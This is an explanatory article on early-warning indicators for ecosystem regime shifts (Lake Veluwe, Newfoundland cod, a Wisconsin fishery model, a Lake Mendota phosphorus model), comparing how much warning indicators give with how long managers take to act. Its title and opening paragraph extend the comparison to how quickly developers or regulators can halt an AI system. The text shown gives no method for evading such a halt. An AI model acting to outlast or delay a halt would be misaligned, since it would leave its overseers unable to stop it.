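# Warning Lead Time and Intervention Lag in Managed Ecosystems, with the Same Comparison for Halting AI Systems

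## What are warning lead time and intervention lag?

Warning lead time is the time between an alarm and the event it warns of. Intervention lag is the time from the same alarm until the people in charge have meaningfully reduced the danger. Some lakes, fisheries and other managed ecosystems change abruptly when a pressure on them grows too large. Certain statistics computed from ordinary monitoring data tend to change beforehand, but this warning is useful only if it leaves managers enough time to respond, so ecologists compare the lead time with the lag. The same comparison applies to AI, where a developer needs time to withdraw a model or stop a training run, a regulator needs time to order either step, and tests for dangerous abilities may or may not give that much notice.

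### A lake and a fishery

In ecology, a regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how an ecosystem works. Lake Veluwe, a shallow Dutch lake dating from 1957, once had clear water over meadows of stoneworts, algae that grow on the bottom like plants. Sewage works and farm streams fed it phosphorus, and by the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone and cyanobacteria clouded the water all year round. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues traced the lake's recovery through decades of monitoring records. Water managers cut the phosphorus load in 1979 from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. The algae in the water thinned promptly, but the whole lake did not become clear until 1996.

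The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed in the early 1990s, after decades of overfishing and a long spell of cold water. Pedersen, Thompson and colleagues (2017) examined 33 years of research trawls in *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*. They found that most other bottom-dwelling fish had declined at the same time and that the mix of species had changed, so they treat the collapse as a regime shift in the whole community. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, intending to reopen it after two years. According to Forward's *In cod we trust* (2026), the closure lasted 32 years and eliminated around 30,000 jobs. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) places the stock in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the collapse. Critics dispute this label, and the campaign sheet *Moving the benchmark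 won't rebuild northern cod* puts the spawning stock at about 540,000 tonnes, below an earlier critical level of around 790,000.

### Driver, state, threshold and hysteresis

The driver is the outside pressure that pushes a system towards a regime shift, which is phosphorus input for the lake and fishing for the cod. The state is the condition that people measure and care about, such as water clarity or tonnes of spawning fish. The threshold is the level of the driver beyond which the present state can no longer sustain itself. The state may hardly change before the driver reaches that level. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, note that rising nutrients often seem to have almost no effect on water clarity in shallow lakes until the lake suddenly shifts to the other regime, so a manager who watches only clarity gets very little warning.

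Reversing a shift often requires reducing its driver below the level that caused the shift, which ecologists call hysteresis. Lake Veluwe lost its plants when phosphorus in the water rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained them only below 0.10. The cause is feedback. Plants hold down the sediment, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae, which keeps the water clear enough for plants to grow. Without plants, wind and bottom-feeding fish such as bream stir up mud, and the murky water keeps new plants from establishing. At Veluwe, this stirred-up sediment delayed recovery more than phosphorus leaking from the lake bed did, and the lake cleared fully only after commercial fishing had removed much of the bream.

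Scheffer and Carpenter's group give a minimal model of the process:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), with f(x) = xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ)

For a lake, x is the amount of nutrient suspended in algae, a is the input from outside (the driver), b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrient, and r·f(x) is recycling within the lake. The function f is near 0 when x is well below h and approaches 1 when x is well above it; a larger p makes the rise steeper. Without recycling, there is one resting point, x = a/b, so halving the input halves x. If recycling rises steeply enough with x (the maximum slope of r·f(x) has to exceed b), the same input can support two resting points, a clear one with almost no recycling and a murky one with recycling near its maximum. If a rises far enough, the clear one disappears. Lowering a to just under that level then achieves little, because recycling now adds nearly r to the outside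 input. For the lake to clear again, the input has to fall until losses exceed input and recycling combined. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) simulates a fuller lake model of this family, in which the clear state vanishes at a phosphorus input of about 1.0 gram per square metre a year and the murky state persists until input drops below about 0.52.

The evidence for cod is less clear. Sguotti, Otto and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, examined 19 collapsed stocks and counted two as fully recovered, six as recovering and eleven as still depleted. North Sea cod remained well below their earlier numbers even after fishing pressure had returned to its previous level. Sguotti's group call this hysteresis and link it to warming water, which in their statistical model changes how a stock responds to fishing. Their explanation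 is plausible, but slow recovery can have other causes, and an abrupt collapse does not by itself prove that two stable states exist. Either way, managers have good reason to act before the threshold, since recovery may take decades.

### Critical slowing down

A system's state may barely change before a shift, but near some thresholds the system recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly, which ecologists call critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, by Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, explains that for thresholds like the lake's, the recovery rate falls smoothly to zero at the threshold, and that in models the decline typically starts well before it. Any useful lead time depends on this early decline.

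The simplest model that shows the effect is

dx = −kx dt + s dW

Here x is the distance of the state from its resting point, k is the recovery rate, dW is a stream of random shocks such as weather, and s sets their size. Left alone, a deviation shrinks in proportion to exp(−kt). With shocks, two processes compete. In a short interval dt, recovery removes 2kV dt from the variance V, and the shocks add s² dt. They balance when

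V = s²/(2k)

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between one observation and the next, taken Δt later, and it equals exp(−k·Δt). It is high when the system recovers slowly, because little of one observation's deviation has faded by the next.

Suppose k falls from 1 to 0.25, with one observation per unit of time. The variance quadruples, from s²/2 to 2s², and the correlation rises from exp(−1), about 0.37, to exp(−0.25), about 0.78. The average of x is still zero, so a chart of yearly means would not show the change.

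How far the variance rises depends on how the shocks arrive. Scheffer and Bascompte's group also describe a version with one shock per time step, in which the same fall in k multiplies the variance by only about 2.2, while the correlation changes exactly as before. Variance can also mislead as an indicator (a measured quantity expected to change before a regime shift), because it quadruples if rougher weather doubles s, even with no loss of resilience. The correlation does not respond to s, which is one reason to track both.

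To follow these quantities through time, analysts use a rolling window. They first remove any slow trend, because a drifting average would inflate both quantities. They then compute the variance and the correlation over the most recent stretch of data (say 20 annual observations), move the window forward one observation, and compute them again. The method responds slowly to change because every window mixes new data with old. If the true variance jumped from 1 to 4, then five years later a 20-year window would hold 15 old values and 5 new ones, and would show a variance of only about 1.75. Field records are also harder to interpret than simulated ones. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* reports that most indicators did no better than chance on plankton records from lakes around the world.

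### Where lead time ends

An analyst might measure warning lead time from the alarm to either of two events. The first is the visible shift, when the lake turns green or the nets come up empty. The second is the last effective date, the latest date on which a given intervention can begin and still avert the shift. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) studied this problem in a model fishery in *Turning back from the brink*, and Biggs describes "a discrete window for policy action", after which nobody can avert the shift.

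The same alarm can count as a success or a failure, depending on which of the two end points is used. Suppose a lake turns green in 2010, and cutting phosphorus would have been effective only until 2004. An alarm in 2006 comes four years before the visible shift but two years too late for a manager to prevent it.

The last effective date also depends on the intervention. In experiments on algal blooms, *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* reports alarms from 1 to 61 days ahead of a bloom. A day may be enough to warn swimmers, but stopping the bloom probably takes longer. The range is measured to the bloom itself, so it does not show how many alarms came early enough to stop one.

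Even a perfect estimate of the threshold would not give the exact date of collapse, because as a system loses resilience, a smaller shock can tip it early. Changes in the farmland around Lake Apopka in Florida had gradually made the lake vulnerable, and in 1947 a hurricane destroyed its water plants and probably set off the collapse in water quality. Prudent managers would therefore aim to act some time before the calculated date.

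### What intervention lag contains

Intervention lag has four parts. The first is confirmation, when someone checks that the alarm is real, usually by collecting more data. The driver may keep rising during each extra season of data collection. The second is decision, when an agency or a legislature settles on a measure. The third is implementation, the time people take to change what they do, for instance by keeping boats in port or spreading less fertiliser. The last is system response, the delay that remains after people have changed their behaviour. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* finds that the spawning stocks of North Sea plaice, saithe and cod track fishing pressure with lags of three, four and five years.

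System response varies greatly with the kind of driver. Managers can cut a fast driver almost at once, but a slow driver falls only gradually whatever they do. Contamin and Ellison (2009), in *Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems*, contrast factory discharge with farm runoff. A factory can close a pipe in a day, but farmland that has absorbed phosphorus for decades keeps leaching it into the lake after farmers stop applying fertiliser. The lag can still be long when the driver is fast. Fishing can stop overnight once a minister signs the order, but the argument over whether to sign may take years. Biggs and her co-authors therefore call for faster policy processes as well as better indicators.

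### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and describe no real ecosystem. A driver rises by one unit a year towards a threshold at 100. The alarm sounds when it stands at 90. For D years managers confirm and deliberate, and the driver keeps its pace. They then bring its growth down evenly to zero over T years. During those T years growth averages half a unit a year, so the driver peaks at

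90 + D + T/2

With D = 5 and T = 10, the driver peaks at exactly 100. One more year of deliberation raises the peak to 101, which crosses the threshold. The last effective date is therefore five years after the alarm, when the driver is only at 95 and the state may still look healthy.

A slower intervention moves that date earlier:

| Years to bring growth to zero (T) | Driver level when action must begin | Last effective date |
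|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 years after the alarm |
| 4 | 98 | 8 years after the alarm |
| 10 | 95 | 5 years after the alarm |
| 20 | 90 | the day of the alarm |
| 30 | 85 | 5 years before the alarm |

The alarm is the same in every row and comes ten years before the threshold would be crossed if nobody acts. That is far too late for an intervention that takes 30 years. A delay in the system's response leaves even less time to decide. If the driver does not respond to the new policy for the first R years, the peak rises by R, and with T = 10 and R = 3 managers have two years to decide instead of five.

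A warning is in time only if the action it prompts begins by the last effective date. That date already allows for implementation and system response, so only confirmation and decision have to fit between the alarm and that date. Subtracting the whole lag from the lead time would give the wrong answer here. With D = 5 and T = 10, the driver stops rising 15 years after the alarm, five years later than an unmanaged driver would have reached 100. It still does not cross the threshold, because its growth slows throughout the last ten of those 15 years.

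## How late can managers act in a model fishery?

In the fishery that Biggs and colleagues modelled, managers could wait until a regime shift was under way if they could cut its driver quickly, but had to begin long before if they could reduce it only gradually. The model is set in the sport fishery of northern Wisconsin, where anglers remove large predatory fish and lakeside homeowners clear trees that would otherwise fall into the water and shelter fish. In Environmental Protection's *Does Nature Have Leading Indicators of Disaster?* (2009), Carpenter, one of the three modellers, says that for a fish this sunken wood is "like a room with a refrigerator".

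### The food web

Adult predators eat small plankton-feeding fish, and the small fish eat the predators' young. Plentiful adults keep the small fish scarce, which protects the young. If the number of adults falls too low, the small fish multiply and eat so many of the young that too few grow up to replace the adults. The lake can therefore settle into a regime dominated by either predators or small fish.

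Heßler and Kamps (2022), in *Quantifying resilience and the risk of regime shifts under strong correlated noise*, reran the model and set out its equations. With A for adult predators, F for small fish and J for young predators, the changes within a year are

dA/dt = −qE·A

dF/dt = D(Fᵣ − F) − c₁FA + random shocks

dJ/dt = −c₂JA − c₃νFJ/(h + ν + c₃F)

The harvest rate qE is the anglers' effort E times the ease of catching a fish, q. Small fish move at rate D between the feeding ground and a protected reservoir Fᵣ, so their numbers climb back towards Fᵣ when few adults eat them. Adults also eat some of the young, at rate c₂. The last term describes the refuge, which young fish leave at rate ν and return to at rate h. The small fish catch them only outside it. Shoreline development lowers h, which leaves more of the young exposed.

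Once a year, the survivors mature and breed:

next year's A = s(A + J), and next year's J = f × next year's A

Here s is the share that survives the turn of the year and f is the number of young per adult. These equations show why the two drivers behave so differently. A year of angling leaves a fraction exp(−qE) of the adults. If a fraction φ of the young survive the same year, the stock exactly replaces itself when

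s(exp(−qE) + fφ) = 1

If s = 0.5 and f = 2, about 92 per cent of the young must survive the year at a harvest rate of 1.78, compared with 55 per cent at a rate of 0.1. A cut in angling lowers the required survival rate in the year it takes effect. New habitat instead raises φ, but only as fast as cover returns to the lake.

### Ten years after onset, or 45 years before

Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009) gives figures for this difference. When angling drove the regime shift, cutting the harvest 10 years into the shift could still prevent a permanent change. When shoreline development drove it, restoration had to start at least 45 years before the shift began. The abstract of the paper by Biggs and colleagues draws the same contrast without the figures.

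Environmental Research Web does not define "onset", which both figures depend on, but runs by Heßler and Kamps help narrow down its meaning. They raised the harvest rate steadily, and the predator regime stopped sustaining itself at a threshold of about 1.78. At about 2.23 the lake reached a point of no return, after which even an abrupt cut to 0.1 failed to save the predators. The small fish passed 21 units only later. Heßler and Kamps chose that level by eye to mark the start of rapid growth towards about 100. If "onset" meant the start of this growth, nobody could avert the shift ten years later, because the lake would already have passed the point of no return. So the ten years probably run from near the threshold. A manager who waits until the small fish are obviously taking over is too late, even with a fast driver.

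The cut in these runs is also severe. At a rate of 2.23, anglers remove about 89 per cent of the adults each year, and at 0.1 they remove about 10 per cent. With a milder cut, the last date on which managers could act effectively would be earlier.

Shoreline restoration is slow because trees take time to grow. Carpenter told Environmental Protection that indicators could detect both kinds of damage before the fishery broke down, but that only fishing policy could change fast enough for the warning to help. For habitat loss, he said, "you have to start over".

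### Why a late cut can still work

Past the threshold, the old regime's equilibrium no longer exists, but the populations take time to move away from where it was. Lade and Gross (2012), in *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions: A Generalized Modeling Approach*, call this lag "bifurcation delay" and note that managers can still avert a shift during it by reversing the driver.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out how much overshoot a system can tolerate. Let P be the driver's greatest excess over the threshold and L the time it spends above the threshold. The system escapes the shift if, approximately,

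d·P·L² ≤ 16

The quantity d measures how strongly the system responds to its driver and equals k²/u, where k is the recovery rate when the driver is a small distance u below the threshold. For a given system, the tolerable peak is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the time spent above the threshold, so doubling the time cuts the tolerable peak to a quarter.

The law follows from a short calculation. Close to the threshold, the system reduces to

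dx/dt = g(P − mt² + wx²)

where x is the displacement of the state from its position at the threshold, and a large positive x means that the shift has happened. The driver's excess, P − mt², is a parabola with its peak at time zero. The term wx² is the feedback that carries the state away, and g sets the overall speed. Now try a state that moves steadily, x = vt. If v = √(m/w), the feedback exactly cancels the fall in the driver at every moment, and the equation reduces to v = gP. This steady path is the borderline case. With a lower peak the state falls back, and with a higher one it runs away, so escape requires P ≤ √(m/w)/g.

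The parabola stays above zero over an interval of length L = 2√(P/m), so m = 4P/L². Substituting this into the condition gives PL² ≤ 4/(g²w). If the driver is instead held fixed at a distance u below the threshold, the recovery rate is k = 2g√(wu), so d = k²/u = 4g²w. In terms of d, the condition is therefore PL² ≤ 16/d.

Ritchie's group tried the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the land and air reflect too much sunlight. The reflected fraction starts at 0.47, and the threshold is about 0.53. In four runs, the fraction rose past the threshold and came back. The third run lies on the boundary, which implies d ≈ 3.7. The products in the table are calculated from this value.

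| Peak overshoot (P) | Time above threshold (L, model units) | d·P·L² | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 2.4 | monsoon recovers |
| 0.02 | 11 | 8.9 | monsoon recovers |
| 0.027 | 12.7 | 16 | borderline |
| 0.03 | 13.3 | 19.5 | monsoon shuts down |

To apply the same arithmetic to an invented fishery, suppose the threshold is a fishing pressure of 100, and yearly counts taken at a pressure of 80 had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.6. Ritchie's group estimate the recovery rate as one minus the autocorrelation, divided by the time between observations, so here k = 0.4 per year. Then d = 0.4²/20 = 0.008. If fishing pressure peaks at 105, L² can be at most 16/(0.008 × 5) = 400, so the pressure can stay above 100 for up to 20 years. If it peaks at 120, the limit is 10 years.

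Their estimate of k is accurate only when the autocorrelation is close to 1. In the simple model of random shocks, the autocorrelation is exactly exp(−k), which gives k ≈ 0.51 and reduces the 20 years to about 16. The shortcut is dangerous in this example because it overestimates the time by about four years.

Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, rewrote the law in terms of the system's recovery time, τ = 1/k, measured at the level where the driver settles. If the driver peaks as far above the threshold as it later settles below it, it must spend less than 4τ above the threshold. The invented fishery has a recovery time of 2.5 years, so the limit for a peak of 120 is again 10 years.

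Ritchie's climate group also showed that a higher overshoot can be safer if it is shorter. They modelled the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, with a threshold at 4°C of global warming. When warming overshot the threshold by 1°C and took about 3,500 years to settle back at 1.5°C, the circulation collapsed lastingly, and its flow fell from 9 million cubic metres a second to 2 million. When warming overshot by 2°C but settled in 1,150 years, the flow weakened and then recovered. It began to recover only after warming had fallen below 4°C, so returning warming exactly to the threshold would not have been enough.

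### How far the law applies to the fishery

The law assumes that the driver changes slowly compared with the system's recovery, that the driver's peak is roughly parabolic, and that the threshold is a fold, where a stable resting point meets an unstable one and both disappear. A sudden fishing ban after years of steady growth does not give the driver a parabolic peak. The law explains why a late cut can work, but it cannot reproduce the ten years in the Wisconsin model.

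An older result that Ritchie and colleagues cite is more useful when a driver keeps rising steadily through a fold. The distance the driver travels past the threshold before the system tips into another state grows with the two-thirds power of the driver's speed. A driver that rises eight times as fast gets four times as far past the threshold, but in half the time. The ten-year window therefore probably depends on how quickly angling was growing, and faster growth would have left fewer years to act.

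Random shocks make any overshoot riskier. Ritchie's group shows that noise can tip a system even if its driver never reaches the threshold. When the driver reverses very slowly relative to the strength of the noise, tipping becomes almost certain. Managers should treat the 16 as an upper limit for calm conditions and aim well below it.

### What the indicators showed

Biggs and colleagues found that the indicators in the model increased greatly only once a shift had begun. This was often too late to avert it, although the ten-year window would be generous if the warning came early. They concluded that the indicators would help only where managers can change the driver quickly and do so as soon as the warning comes.

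This is partly because of how recovery slows near a fold. Since d is nearly constant there, k = √(d·u), and the recovery rate k falls with the square root of the remaining distance u. The variance is proportional to 1/k, so it grows very slowly at first and steeply at the end. The table extends this square-root rule over the whole approach, for a driver that rises at a constant pace and monitoring that starts 90 years before the threshold.

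| Years before the threshold | Variance relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 90 | 1.0 |
| 45 | 1.4 |
| 22 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 |

At 45 years, when shoreline restoration would have to begin, the variance has risen by about 40 per cent. A variance estimated from 20 independent yearly observations has a standard error of about 32 per cent, so managers could not reliably tell this rise from chance. A tripling would be much easier to notice, but it comes 35 years too late to start restoring the shoreline. After the crossing, the state itself starts to shift, and the variance in any window that includes this movement is large partly because it measures the shift.

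Sparse data delay the signal further. Lade and Gross ran the Wisconsin model and compared variance calculated from dense samples, as Biggs's group had done, with variance calculated from one observation a year. The yearly variance rose only during or after the transition.

Heßler and Kamps tested whether each indicator showed a clear upward trend by the point of no return. They counted a trend as clear when the data favoured a rising line over a flat one by more than 100 to 1. They used about 50 observations a year and nine noise settings (white, pink and red noise, each at three strengths). In white noise each shock is independent of the last, while in pink and red noise successive shocks resemble one another.

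| Indicator | Clear trend, raw data | Clear trend, seasonal cycle removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 2 of 9 settings | 9 of 9 |
| Standard deviation | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Skewness (how lopsided the fluctuations are) | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Drift slope | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The drift slope is Heßler and Kamps's own indicator. They fit an equation to each window of data and estimate how strongly the system is pulled back to its resting point. The slope is negative when the system is stable and reaches zero when that pull disappears. They left out kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, because its curves fluctuated too much to interpret.

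The result for the standard deviation conflicts with an earlier test on the same model, in which Perretti and colleagues found the standard deviation to be the most robust of the standard indicators. The choice of noise, window and seasonal correction seems to matter a great deal. The later test may also overstate how early the warning comes, because a trend that is clear over the whole record up to the point of no return may have become clear only in the last few years. Heßler and Kamps found that neither their method nor the standard indicators worked with only one observation a year.

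Knowledge of the food web can make up for some of the missing data. Lade and Gross specified which fish eat which, added rough figures for adult mortality, reproduction and the inflow of small fish, and estimated the system's stability from yearly records of both populations and the catch. Their signal was about as good as the densely sampled variance, though they thought it might come too early. An early signal would be welcome if the driver is slow. The test used only simulated data, but they made it fairer by deliberately leaving the young predators out of their description, so that it was simpler than the model that generated the data.

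### Acting at a critical level

Most early-warning methods look for a change in an indicator. Detecting one takes a baseline and enough new data to rule out chance, and the driver keeps rising in the meantime. Biggs's group argue for choosing a critical level in advance and acting when the indicator reaches it. As Heßler and Kamps quote them, this would require researchers to define such levels, link them to the human pressure an ecosystem can sustain in the long term, and find indicators whose levels apply reasonably well across types of ecosystem.

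The spectral density ratio is their candidate. Spectral density describes how much of a record's variance comes from slow swings and how much from rapid ones, and the ratio divides the density at a low frequency by the density at a high frequency. As recovery slows, each disturbance lasts longer, so slow swings gain more than rapid ones. For the simple model of random shocks, the density at frequency ω is proportional to s²/(k² + ω²), with s now the size of the shocks, and the ratio is

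(k² + ω²ₕᵢ𝓰ₕ)/(k² + ω²ₗₒᵥᵥ)

The size of the shocks cancels out of the ratio, so rougher weather alone does not trigger a warning. With frequencies of 0.1 and 2, the ratio rises from about 5 to 56 as k falls from 1 to 0.25, while the variance only quadruples. At the threshold, k = 0, the ratio would be 400. Because its value there is known, the ratio is a natural basis for a critical level. Biggs and colleagues wanted critical levels that correspond to a switch in the ecosystem's attractor, the state towards which it settles.

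Applying a warning level to another ecosystem is harder. In this simple model, each ratio corresponds to a particular k, measured per year. A healthy forest recovers far more slowly than a healthy plankton community, so a level that signals danger in one could be normal in the other. Researchers would first have to know each ecosystem's healthy recovery rate, then scale the frequencies to it.

The right alarm level also depends on the driver. An alarm tied to the attractor switch could work for a manager who can close a fishery within the following ten years. For a manager restoring a shoreline, the same alarm would come at least 45 years late if onset means the threshold. That manager needs a much lower alarm level, where the indicator has hardly moved. Heßler and Kamps propose zero as the critical level for their drift slope, but with the seasonal cycle removed, the slope reached zero only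 around the point of no return or the visible transition. Its steady upward trend would be useful well before that if managers agreed to act on it.

### What the model leaves out

In the simulations, angling falls as soon as the modellers cut it, and the model does not include delays from political disputes. A real agency would spend some of the ten years noticing the alarm, checking it and arguing about it. If the alarm came four years after the threshold and confirmation took two more, the agency would have four years left to decide, and fishing would have to drop almost immediately afterwards.

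The food web is also very simple. Random shocks affect only the small fish, and each scenario has one driver, whereas a real lake can lose its predators and its sunken wood together. The equations suggest that the two losses would compound each other. With the illustrative values used above, a fall in the survival of the young from 92 to 80 per cent halves the harvest rate that the stock can sustain, from about 1.8 to 0.9. This also suggests that managers could partly compensate for lost wood by cutting angling while trees grow back. That would stop working once fewer than half of the young survived, because the stock would then shrink even with no fishing.

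Modellers know the threshold from their own equations, but a manager has to estimate it. In the invented fishery, fishing pressure peaked at 105 and spent 20 years above a threshold of 100, which was exactly borderline. If the true threshold were 5 per cent lower, at 95, the same rise and fall would peak 10 units above it and stay above it for about 28 years. The earlier counts would have been made only 15 units below the threshold, so d would be about 0.0107. That makes d·P·L² about 85, more than five times the limit, and the fishery would collapse.

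## How much warning does a lake need when its soils store phosphorus?

In a model of Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, managers needed at least 35 years' warning to stop farm runoff from turning the lake green, even if farmers stopped adding phosphorus to the land almost immediately, but the best indicators gave about five years' warning. When the phosphorus came from a factory pipe, 30 years was enough for even a slow response, and the same indicators gave about 40. Contamin and Ellison calculated the warning needed and the warning available from the same equations, so they are directly comparable.

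### Phosphorus in soil, water and sediment

Carpenter and Brock built the original model, and Contamin and Ellison added the pipe. It tracks phosphorus in the soil of the surrounding land (U), in the water (X) and in the lake-bed sediment (M), all in grams per square metre of lake:

dU/dt = Fₐ − cUH

dX/dt = Fᵢ + cUH(1 + ε·dW₁/dt) − (s + h)X + M·R(X)(r + σ·dW₂/dt)

dM/dt = sX − bM − M·R(X)(r + σ·dW₂/dt)

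Fₐ is the yearly net addition of phosphorus to the soil, mostly fertiliser minus what the harvest removes. A fraction c of the soil's stock washes into the lake each year, multiplied by H, a random factor that averages 1 and represents the variation between wet and dry years. The pipe discharges Fᵢ straight into the water. The water loses phosphorus by settling (s = 0.7 a year) and through the outflow (h = 0.15). The sediment loses a little to permanent burial (b = 0.001) and returns some to the water, at a rate of up to r = 0.019. The dW terms add variation within each year, from irregular rain and wind that stirs up the lake bed.

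The feedback is in the recycling function,

R(X) = X^q/(m^q + X^q), with m = 2.4 g/m² and q = 8

R has the same form as f(x) in the minimal lake model and rises very steeply. Recycling is at 0.4 per cent of its maximum when X = 1.2 and at 50 per cent when X = 2.4. Contamin and Ellison count the regime shift as having happened once the average X exceeds 2.4.

Unlike the discharge from a pipe, which ends when the pipe is closed, phosphorus runoff continues for centuries after farmers stop adding phosphorus, because only a fraction c = 0.00115 of the phosphorus in the soil runs off each year. It takes about 870 grams in the soil to supply one gram of runoff a year. If farmers add 8 grams in a year, that addition contributes less than 0.01 gram to the next year's runoff, so stopping it makes almost no immediate difference. With no further additions, the stock would take about 600 years to halve.

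### How far inputs must fall after a shift

Batt and colleagues simplified the model by replacing runoff and pipe with a single input, I. Their version makes it possible to work out the thresholds by hand. When the lake is at rest, phosphorus enters as fast as it leaves by outflow and burial, so I = hX + bM. The sediment is also in balance, which gives M = sX/(b + rR). Combining the two,

I = X·(h + bs/(b + rR(X)))

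With almost no recycling, the bracket equals 0.85. With recycling near its maximum, it equals 0.185, so the same input supports more than four times as much phosphorus in the water. As X increases, the right-hand side rises to a peak of about 0.998 at X = 1.35, falls to about 0.520 at X = 2.45, and then rises again. The lake has no clear equilibrium when the input is above the peak value, and no murky equilibrium when it is below the trough value. Batt's group found the same two thresholds, 0.9976 and 0.5195 grams per square metre a year.

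A lake that turns green just above the upper threshold therefore stays green until its input has fallen by about 48 per cent. A manager who controls a large enough pipe can make that cut in a day. If all of the input is runoff, it shrinks by only about 0.115 per cent a year after farmers stop adding phosphorus, and the same cut takes

ln(0.9976/0.5195)/0.00115 ≈ 570 years

Even then the lake would not clear at once, because the sediment would still be releasing phosphorus.

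The exact thresholds depend on the lake and the model. *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* uses a much more detailed shallow-lake model and finds two stable states at phosphorus inputs between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre a day, or about 0.47 to 1.35 grams a year. The lower threshold is close to Mendota's, and the upper one is about a third higher than Mendota's. Ecologists dispute how common two stable states are in nature. In multi-year averages from hundreds of Danish and North American lakes, the amount of algae follows nutrients closely, with no sign of two separate groups of lakes.

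### How much warning managers need

The real Lake Mendota turned green in the nineteenth century, so the simulations describe a clean lake with Mendota's properties. In one set of runs, the pipe's discharge rose from 0 to 1.2 grams per square metre a year over 300 years, while additions to the soil stayed at 0.3. The other set had no pipe, and additions to the soil rose from 0.3 to 10. In both sets, the lake shifted sometime between years 225 and 275.

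Contamin and Ellison then restarted each simulation from the year of the shift, from the year before it, and so on back in time, with a manager now cutting the inputs. They tried three kinds of response and ran each combination 200 times.

| Response | Years before action begins | Further years to full effect | Share of input that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 50 | 50% |
| Intermediate | 5 | 10 | 10% |
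| Fast | 0 | 2 | none |

The years before action account for confirming the warning and deciding what to do, and the years to full effect account for carrying out the decision. The equations determine the lake's own delay.

When the pipe caused the rise, the slow response prevented the shift if it started 30 years ahead. When farmland caused it, the fast response had to start at least 35 years ahead and the slow one at least 70. A manager who could stop all additions to the soil within two years therefore needed more warning than one who took 60 years to halve a pipe's discharge.

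The size of the soil store explains the 35 years. Under this farm schedule, runoff passes the upper threshold of about 1.0 around year 200, but X takes some 45 more years to reach 2.4 because the lake responds slowly, much as the model fishery took years to move away from its old equilibrium. If farmers stop adding phosphorus, runoff falls by only 4 per cent in 35 years. The fast response therefore does little more than hold runoff at its current level, and it works only if that level is still below the threshold or barely above it.

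Batt's group saw the same delay when they raised the input steadily over 200 years. The input crossed the upper threshold about 30 years before the run ended, but the phosphorus in the water never jumped. A manager watching the water would have had no clear sign that the input had crossed the threshold.

The 70-year figure for the slow response is probably too optimistic. Seventy years before the shift, farmers in the simulation are adding about 6 grams of phosphorus a year to the soil, while less than 1 gram washes out. If they halved the additions to 3 grams, the soil would still gain phosphorus, and runoff would keep rising towards 3 grams a year, far above the threshold. By these equations, the slow response would only postpone the shift unless farmers made deeper cuts later.

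Intervening can still be worthwhile when it is too late to keep a lake clear. In the simulations, the earlier managers intervened, the sooner the lake returned to its clear state.

### How much warning the indicators gave

The farmland runs also show that the signal is faint when managers most need it. The first two columns below are from Contamin and Ellison, and the third follows from the recycling function.

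| Years before the shift | Recycling, as a share of its maximum | Phosphorus in the water (g/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 22 | 1% | 1.35 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.4 |

At 35 years, the deadline for the fast response, recycling is still below 1 per cent of its maximum. An indicator has to detect such a low level of recycling against the normal variation in weather and runoff.

Contamin and Ellison tested six indicators using 36 measurements of phosphorus in the water each summer. Three were versions of the standard deviation, one came from the frequency spectrum, and one was a parameter in a simple forecasting model that they updated every year. The sixth was the phosphorus level itself, which they included to see whether the other five improved on it.

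The two best indicators were the spectral indicator and the standard deviation around a straight line fitted to each summer's data. Each year starts with a pulse of phosphorus from the land, which varies greatly with the weather. Subtracting the fitted line removes the lake's gradual adjustment to that pulse. The spectral indicator detects rapid spikes within the summer, which appear when wind releases phosphorus from the lake bed in bursts. In critical slowing down, by contrast, slow swings grow more than rapid ones. Contamin and Ellison suggest choosing the frequency band to suit the process behind the shift, so managers need at least a rough understanding of how their ecosystem works.

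They also turned the indicators into an alarm rule. A manager records the 20 most recent spikes in the indicator and calculates their average and standard deviation. The alarm sounds when a new spike exceeds the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. A smaller number makes the alarm more sensitive.

An alarm can fail by coming too late for the intervention or by coming before recycling has even begun. Contamin and Ellison combine the two failures as

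error = (percentage of runs with a premature alarm) + 5 × (percentage of runs with a late alarm)

An error of 30 could mean that 30 per cent of the alarms were premature and none late, or that 6 per cent were late and none premature. An alarm that always sounded on the first day would score 100, and one that always came too late would score 500. With a weight of 5 for late alarms and 1 for premature ones, a manager facing a simple choice between acting now and waiting should act once the chance that waiting would be too late exceeds one in six. Contamin and Ellison call the factor of five arbitrary and say that other weights would not change the overall pattern. However, a different factor would change the number of years at which the error passes 30.

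With realistic variability, the two best indicators kept the error below 30 per cent up to about 5 years ahead for farmland and about 40 years ahead for the pipe.

| Source of phosphorus | Warning needed | Warning available |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe, slow response | 30 years | about 40 years |
| Farmland, fast response | at least 35 years | about 5 years |
| Farmland, slow response | at least 70 years | about 5 years |

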